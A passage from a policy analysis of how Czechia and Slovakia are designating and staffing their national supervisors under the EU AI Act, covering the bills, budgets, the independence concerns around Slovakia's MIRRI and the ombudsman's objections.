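The contact person on that document was Anna Hroudová, the confederation's manager for the digital economy. On 1 September 2026 she became head of ČTÚ's new AI supervision unit, which the office announced in *CTU to strengthen supervision of AI starting in September* (2026). She will help enforce a law that she had worked on for the companies it covers. The comments were fairly technical, and one would make enforcement easier. People who know the AI Act well are scarce, and many work in industry. But the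 move gives ČTÚ a reason to be open about how it handles cases involving the confederation's members.

Hroudová said she wanted the Český telekomunikační úřad (ČTÚ) to focus on real risks and to be a partner that helps firms apply the rules as well as an enforcer. A ČTÚ leaflet promises a "maximally accommodating and effective" approach. This should suit small firms that want to comply but do not know how, though it is less reassuring for anyone who expects the office to confront companies unwilling to comply.

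The new unit started with Hroudová and three experts. According to the ministry's explanatory report on the bill, ČTÚ needs at least 24 posts in three new departments, so it began with about a sixth of the staff it needs.

### The bill and its progress

After the consultation, the bill took another year to reach the cabinet. The government's Legislative Council, which reviews drafts, discussed it in August 2026, and the ministry added the changes from the AI Omnibus. The ministry warned that the Commission could open infringement proceedings over the missed deadline, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026). The ministry therefore proposed that the law take effect on the fifteenth day after publication.

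The cabinet named Czechia's authorities in May 2025 but only told them to prepare, and ČTÚ still cannot inspect or fine anyone under the Act. Some accounts, including i-star.cz's, nevertheless credit Czechia with meeting the August 2025 deadline because the authorities had been named. In *2 August 2026 as a key date for the transparency rules* (2026), ČTÚ advised companies to check whether they had to label AI-generated content or tell people that they were talking to a chatbot, although it could not enforce these duties.

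After the cabinet approved the bill on 9 November 2026, it was due to go to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. Any later step in parliament is unconfirmed. The Czech law that puts the Digital Services Act into effect is a discouraging precedent. It passed the lower house only in November 2026, more than two and a half years late, as Domácí Politika's *142 poslanců poslalo zákon o digitální ekonomice do Senátu* (2026) reported. Only one deputy voted against it, so a bill can take years even with little opposition.

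### Who would do what, and at what cost

The bill spreads the work across existing bodies instead of creating a new one. The ombudsman and the data protection office already have their role in protecting fundamental rights, while the other AI Act roles below depend on the bill:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| ČTÚ | Main market surveillance authority and single point of contact |
| Czech National Bank | Supervises AI at banks, insurers and other firms it already oversees |
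| Office for Personal Data Protection | Market surveillance in certain areas, as well as fundamental rights |
| ÚNMZ, the standards office | Notifying authority |
| Czech Agency for Standardisation | Runs the regulatory sandbox |
| Ombudsman | Fundamental rights: can investigate and recommend |

The standardisation agency has signed a memorandum with the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, an industry group, to develop and test systems in the sandbox. Zdeněk Veselý, the agency's director, said he expected it to be useful in the car industry, for example.

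The ministry puts the cost at more than 207 million crowns (roughly €8.5 million) for 2026 to 2028. Much of 2026 had passed before the cabinet approved the bill, so the supervisors will probably start later than the budget assumes.

Public authorities that break the rules would face a fine of at most 10 million crowns, about €400,000. The AI Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies. A low limit makes some sense because taxpayers would pay the fine, but a large ministry may easily afford the maximum, and public bodies can use AI on people who have no alternative. An order to correct or stop using a system would probably matter more than a fine.

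A supervisor that finds a breach could also first ask the firm to correct it, and would not open proceedings if the firm did so, according to a ministry post of 9 November mirrored on zpravobot.news. Havlíček said in the same post that the government was giving firms clearer rules and room to test new products safely.

This is a sensible way to save time when a company makes an honest mistake in its paperwork. The risk is that companies have less reason to comply before an inspection, because they can avoid a fine by correcting the problem afterwards. With so few inspectors, some may never be checked. A later correction also doesn't help people whom the system has already treated unfairly. Much depends on how often supervisors use the option, which the ministry describes as discretionary.

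### Two objections the ministry took to cabinet

The bill reached the cabinet with two disputes unresolved. Domácí Politika reported the day before the meeting that the Office for Personal Data Protection questioned its role and argued that it would not receive enough money for its new tasks. The National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) wanted to give opinions only on matters covered by its own legislation.

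The complaint about funding is the stronger part of the data protection office's objection, because the AI Act requires governments to fund their supervisors adequately. The office's role is harder to assign to another body, because few others in Czechia would meet the Act's stricter standard of independence for sensitive uses such as police biometrics.

NÚKIB reasonably argues that it should not have to interpret a law that others enforce. But the AI Act itself sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. If NÚKIB does not advise on those, ČTÚ will have to fill some of its 24 posts with people who can. The ministry's replies to both objections are unconfirmed, as is whether it changed the text before the cabinet approved it.

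### A complaint about a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a Czech bank for a loan. The bank's software gives her a low score, the bank turns her down, and she suspects that her address lowered the score. Credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act is meant to cover cases like this.

In December 2026 she cannot get any Czech authority to enforce the AI Act for her. She can complain to the bank, or to the Office for Personal Data Protection under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR gives people rights when an algorithm makes a significant decision about them. If she suspects discrimination, she can also complain to the ombudsman, who can investigate and make recommendations but cannot fine the bank.

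Once the bill becomes law, her AI Act complaint should go to the Czech National Bank, because it supervises the bank that refused her. If she sends it to ČTÚ, the best-known contact for AI, ČTÚ would presumably have to pass it on. ČTÚ would supervise a shop that scores customers before letting them pay in instalments, unless the central bank already supervises it.

A complaint in early 2027 would still achieve little. The central bank could check whether the software breaks one of the Act's bans, but the high-risk duties begin only that December. Even then, the bank would first have to establish whether the software is old enough to be exempt.

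If the bank bought its software from a technology company, the central bank would look at how the bank used it, while the vendor's duties would probably fall to the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ). ČTÚ has explained that the competent authority depends on who provides the system, who uses it and, where the EU's AI Office may be involved, who made the underlying model, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to know more than the name of her bank.

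## Slovakia: a ministry in charge of both AI policy and AI supervision

MIRRI, the ministry that writes Slovakia's AI policy, promotes AI and wants more control over how the state buys it. Under a bill that reached the cabinet on 26 August 2026, MIRRI would also coordinate AI supervision from 1 January 2027, seventeen months after the EU deadline for designating authorities. The bill's stage in parliament is unconfirmed. In September and October, coalition politicians discussed abolishing the ministry.

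### From a deputy prime minister's office to a ministry

In 2020 a new government turned the deputy prime minister's office, which already handled digital policy, into a full ministry. The ministry kept responsibility for EU funds, regional development, state IT and AI policy.

The old office left a strategy for Slovakia's digital transformation, adopted in 2019 and running to 2030, which covered AI as one of several new technologies. Whether its first action plan set specific AI targets is unconfirmed. A second plan covers 2023 to 2026. The plan's progress was on a government council's agenda in October 2024, according to the minutes in MIRRI's *Zaznam XXVII. zasadnutie RV SR* (2024).

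On 4 July 2025, the government appointed a senior official dedicated to AI, called a plenipotentiary, or proxy. In *AI Legislative Guide*, a law firm's overview, Maschkanova describes the role as advisory, with a mandate to support the development of AI alongside other state bodies. Radoslav Štefánek held the post by that September and spent three months examining how ready the state was. He met with the heads of ministries and other central bodies more than 20 times and held three round tables with experts.

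### The AI vision of December 2025

Štefánek and MIRRI published their conclusions in *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* on 18 December 2025. It is unusually blunt for a government document. Each ministry was buying AI separately, which cost the state millions of euros in lost discounts. State registers were full of "dirty" data that needed cleaning before it could be used for machine learning. Officials either avoided AI for fear of breaking data protection law or used public tools with no safeguards.

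The vision has six pillars: infrastructure, public administration, economic growth, ethics and child protection, education, and international cooperation. Its most ambitious idea is to make Slovakia a hub for energy and computing. AI data centres need a lot of steady electricity, and Slovakia has nuclear and hydroelectric power. The state would offer investors suitable sites with strong grid connections and faster permits, and reserve some of the computing capacity for itself and for researchers. In June 2026 Štefánek also saw great potential in linking data centres with the car industry, which might one day build autonomous vehicles or humanoid robots, according to *Splnomocnenec Štefánek* (2026), a report on the TASR agency's news site, Teraz.sk.

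MIRRI is more cautious about AI models and rejects building a large one from scratch as too expensive and risky. Instead, the state would collect Slovak laws and official decisions in a machine-readable archive and use them to further train an existing open model on infrastructure it controls. This seems a sensible choice for a small country, but it depends on the state cleaning its data, which is probably the slowest part of the plan.

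The ministry set itself three deadlines:

| Deadline | Main goals |
|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | National AI strategy submitted to the cabinet; central team of AI experts; a single process for approving AI purchases |
| End of 2026 | Pilot projects; first version of the Slovak text archive; law implementing the AI Act in force |
| End of 2027 | AI assistants across public administration; a pilot data centre; fully working sandboxes for firms |

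The law is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027, at least a day after its deadline. The target date for the sandbox is also later than the EU deadline of August 2027. MIRRI suggests cross-border sandboxes with Austria, Czechia and Poland, which could help Slovakia catch up if those countries agree.

MIRRI called the vision an invitation to debate, not a final strategy. It is unconfirmed whether the cabinet has since adopted a national AI strategy. The vision has no total budget. It relies on EU programmes, private investors, loans and state money, and projects would have to show that they save time or money.

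The ministry reports that up to a third of companies that had chosen to go digital were also taking steps towards AI. Many firms at the core of the economy had not completed the early stages of digitalisation. The ministry's figure excludes firms that have not started to digitalise, so it does not measure the share of all Slovak firms that use AI. That share and the EU average for comparison are unconfirmed.

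### A register of the state's AI systems, and a new council

The government has extensive plans for its own use of AI. *Strategický prístup k AI v podmienkach Slovenskej republiky* (Liska, 2026), slides for a MIRRI workshop, lists targets from the national plan for state IT. By 2030 the state would automate 40 per cent of its deterministic processes, those where fixed rules lead to one result. It would also introduce 12 AI assistants for common life situations and use AI in 20 important decision-making processes, such as analysing the effects of new laws.

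Under the safeguards in the same slides, public bodies would have to enter every AI system in a central register before using it. They would also have to assess the impact on fundamental rights of any system that affects citizens. This requirement would go further than the AI Act's, which covers only certain high-risk systems. A person would make any final decision that had legal force.

If the register is complete and public, someone who suspects that software helped to refuse them a benefit could check whether the office uses any, and a journalist could see which systems the state relies on most. It is unconfirmed whether the register has opened or will be public.

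On 8 April 2026 the cabinet approved MIRRI's proposal for a Government Council for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence. The council's statute, Vláda SR's *Štatút Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky pre digitálnu transformáciu a umelú inteligenciu* (2026), makes it an advisory, coordinating and initiating body, so it can propose policy but does not supervise anyone. It replaces an earlier council on digitising public administration. According to TASR's *Government to Set-up New Council for Digital Transformation and AI* (2026), its added tasks are to shape digital policy priorities and check whether bills on digital matters are consistent with one another.

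### The AI bill, from August 2025 to the cabinet

The first draft of the Slovak AI law went to other ministries for comment on 1 August 2025, one day before the EU deadline for designating authorities. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but no AI law was in place by then. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Slovakia* notes that by mid-December 2025 the official Collection of Laws contained no Slovak AI act. Parliament had instead amended an older law on checking that products meet the required standards, effective from January 2026.

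The ministry then started again with a broader bill, LP/2026/17, which went to the government's Legislative Council in August 2026. Teraz.sk's *MIRRI* (2026) reported that the bill responds to the AI Act and two other EU laws, the Data Act and the Data Governance Act. Covering all three in one bill spares parliament separate debates, but a dispute about data sharing could now delay AI supervision too.

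The supervisor has also changed along the way, or at least its description has:

| Version | Lead role in supervision | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, August 2025 | MIRRI | 1 January 2026 |
| LP/2026/17, February 2026 | Office for Digital Integrity, as market surveillance authority | Unconfirmed |
| Cabinet, 26 August 2026 | MIRRI as coordinator; the Office's role is unconfirmed | 1 January 2027 |

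The last entry comes from Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026). "Coordinate" could mean two different things. MIRRI might only organise the work of an Office for Digital Integrity and several sectoral regulators, or it might take over the Office's job and inspect companies itself. The second arrangement would raise much more serious doubts about independence, but the first could also raise doubts if the Office is part of the ministry. The Office's legal relationship to MIRRI is unconfirmed.

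Neighbouring Poland instead plans to make a new commission its only market surveillance authority, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a policy brief by the think tank interface.

The National Council, Slovakia's parliament, normally debates a bill in three readings before it goes to the president. If the AI bill has not completed those steps by the end of December, the government will have to move the start date again.

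In September 2026 the chair of ZMOS, the association of Slovak towns and municipalities, argued that one separate law could not deal with AI on its own, as Teraz.sk's *ZMOS* (2026) reported. He has a point, since a town that uses AI also has to follow rules on data protection, procurement and administrative decisions. That is a reason to fix those laws too, but not to delay passing the AI law.

### Who would handle a complaint about a refused loan

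The first draft gave MIRRI the main responsibility and left some areas to specialised bodies. Maschkanova cites the National Security Authority for cybersecurity and the Office for Personal Data Protection for personal data as examples. The division of powers in the version sent to the cabinet is unconfirmed.

The AI Act makes the financial supervisor the default authority for AI that banks use in providing financial services, such as credit-scoring systems, although a government may choose another body if it ensures coordination. In Slovakia the financial supervisor is the central bank, Národná banka Slovenska. A complaint from a man who thinks a bank's software rejected him unfairly would therefore probably go to the central bank, unless the bill names another body. If he writes to MIRRI because he has read that it coordinates AI supervision, the ministry would have to forward his complaint.

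In December 2026 he is in much the same position as the Czech applicant and can turn only to the bank and the data protection office. The Slovak ombudsman has powers only over public authorities and so cannot help him with a private bank. As in Czechia, the high-risk duties on credit scoring will not apply until late 2027, whatever happens to the bill.

### The case for a coordinating ministry

MIRRI's best argument is that Slovakia has too few AI specialists and too little money to give every regulator its own. If each regulator hires separately, they will compete for the same few people, and some will get nobody. One ministry could build a central team and lend its experts to whoever needs them. The vision proposes such a team to help public bodies with their AI projects, and supervisors face a similar shortage.

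Coordination should also make decisions more consistent. Without it, the central bank and the data protection office might interpret the same sentence of the AI Act differently, and a company that sells to both banks and employers would have to comply with both interpretations. MIRRI wrote the bill and follows the EU negotiations. It already knows what other governments are doing, which a new regulator would need a year or two to learn.

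There is also a democratic argument for having a ministry supervise AI, because a minister answers to parliament and voters can punish a government whose supervisor does nothing. If an independent office has a vague mandate and a small budget, its failure can go unnoticed for years.

Some of this is persuasive, but nearly all the evidence in the vision is about how the state buys and runs its own technology. Somebody does need to stop ministries from buying incompatible systems. It does not follow that the same body should decide whether those systems, or a private company's, comply with the law. Slovakia could centralise purchasing at MIRRI and give supervision to another body.

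### MIRRI as buyer, promoter and supervisor

The AI Act requires supervisors to act independently and impartially, but it does not bar ministries from being supervisors. MIRRI would find it harder than most ministries to meet this requirement because it wants to do so much with AI itself.

Under the current plans, MIRRI could approve the purchase of a system that sorts applications for a disability allowance, set the technical and ethical standards it had to meet, and enter it in the register. The slides also place an AI ethics board at the ministry. If the system rejected people who qualified, MIRRI would be coordinating the supervision of a product it had chosen. Central purchasing makes this worse, because dozens of offices might be running the same software. Switching it off would be expensive and embarrassing, and would set back the ministry's own automation targets.

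The conflict extends to companies. The vision proposes vouchers for firms that develop AI and incentives for data centre investors. In February 2026 the ministry began consulting on a national laboratory for AI in cybersecurity, according to TASR's *MIRRI Launches Public Consultation Procedure on National AI CyberLab Project* (2026). Promoting AI is part of MIRRI's job and none of this is improper, but it gives officials a reason to hope that the firms they have supported pass inspection.

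Courts can review the ministry's decisions, but this is a better check on a supervisor that is too harsh than on one that does too little. A company that is fined will appeal, while someone harmed because an inspection never happened may not know there was anything to challenge. A defender of the arrangement could still argue that ministries often contain both promoters and inspectors. It is unconfirmed whether the bill protects supervisors from the minister's instructions or has another body supervise the state's own systems.

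Supervising police use of biometrics is a separate problem, because the AI Act requires the supervisor to be more independent. The data protection office would be a more natural choice for this role than a ministry.

### The ombudsman's objections

The strongest official criticism came from the ombudsman (Verejný ochranca práv), who commented on the bill in February 2026. He marked his comments, *Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o umelej inteligencii*, as fundamental, the weightier category in Slovak consultations. In them, he complained that the government had put his office on its list of fundamental rights bodies in November 2024 without telling him first.

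The ombudsman's main concern was a gap in protection. The government named two rights bodies, his office and the data protection office. But he has no power over private companies, and the law also excludes courts, prosecutors and police investigators from his remit. The AI Act identifies banking, insurance, criminal investigation and justice as areas where people are likely to need protection from high-risk systems. He suggested involving other bodies, such as the Slovak National Centre for Human Rights and the commissioners for children and for people with disabilities, and stating clearly what each would do.

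He also asked what would happen if the supervisor violated someone's rights, for example by ignoring a complaint. The Office for Digital Integrity would be a public authority and so within his remit, but the bill did not explain how he would check its work or what he could do if it failed. The same question applies if MIRRI is the supervisor.

Finally, he wanted money and staff. The bill's budget estimate left out his office, although he expected to need lawyers who understand AI, secure technology for confidential documents and outside experts. He warned that without them his new role would exist only on paper. In October 2024, the justice ministry had already made a similar point about the cost to such bodies.

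These objections have become more serious since the AI Omnibus made rights bodies send their requests through the market surveillance authority. If MIRRI takes that role, an ombudsman investigating one of the ministry's own AI systems would have to ask the ministry to obtain the evidence. The ministry could not lawfully refuse, but a slow reply could do almost as much damage. The ombudsman had already asked for formal procedures for working with the supervisors. It is unconfirmed whether MIRRI added them or accepted his other comments.

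### Slovensko.Digital and the new council

The civic association Slovensko.Digital has criticised the state's IT projects for years. In October 2025, after MIRRI suspended some projects for modernising electronic services, the group said the decision confirmed its warnings. It also said officials were preparing new projects non-transparently and unlawfully, according to TASR's *Slovensko.Digital* (2025). The association had a seat on the earlier government council, alongside employers, regional governments and computer scientists.

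MIRRI did not invite Slovensko.Digital to the new AI council. The ministry said the council would focus on AI and the digital agenda, not on eGovernment (the state's electronic services), according to Teraz.sk's *Rezort investícií nepozval Slovensko.Digital do novej rady pre AI* (12 November 2026).

This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's April statement, which listed electronic public services and the delivery of eGovernment systems among the council's tasks. The vision also treats AI largely as a way to improve public administration, so a group that knows why earlier state IT projects failed would have a lot to contribute.

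The stated reason for the decision is weak, although a government may choose its own advisers, a smaller council might work faster, and the timing does not prove that MIRRI was punishing a critic. The decision also affects how much people can trust the ministry as a supervisor, because an authority that has to judge its own projects needs people around it who are willing to say when something has gone wrong. Slovensko.Digital can still point out problems in public, but it will hear about plans later and will be absent when council members discuss them.

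### Fico's call for strict rules, and a ministry that may not last

On 13 November 2026, the day after the news about the council, Prime Minister Robert Fico said that AI must be strictly regulated and that it was moving to the top of the EU's agenda, according to Teraz.sk's *Fico* (2026). Which new rules he wants, if any, is unconfirmed.

Fico may well be sincere, and strict European rules would protect people in a small country that has little influence over large AI companies. But the EU already has a detailed AI law, and his government had still not established a national supervisor in law when the bill reached the cabinet in August 2026. Passing the bill and funding the supervisors would do more for Slovaks in 2027 than another round of EU legislation, which would take years to negotiate.

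His coalition has meanwhile raised the possibility of abolishing the ministry that is supposed to coordinate the work. No decision has been confirmed, and no successor ministry is known. It is also unclear where the AI duties would go. They might move to another ministry along with state IT, or the deputy prime minister's office might return in some form. Parliament would have to amend the law on the organisation of the government and reassign the EU funds that MIRRI manages.

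A reorganisation could delay the supervisors' preparations for the high-risk rules by months, even though Slovakia's duties under the AI Act would remain and a new ministry could inherit the staff and files. Specialists may be reluctant to join a team that might soon have a different employer, and companies would not know whom to ask for guidance. A separate regulator would be less exposed to such disruption, which is a practical argument for reviving the Office for Digital Integrity if the government has dropped it.
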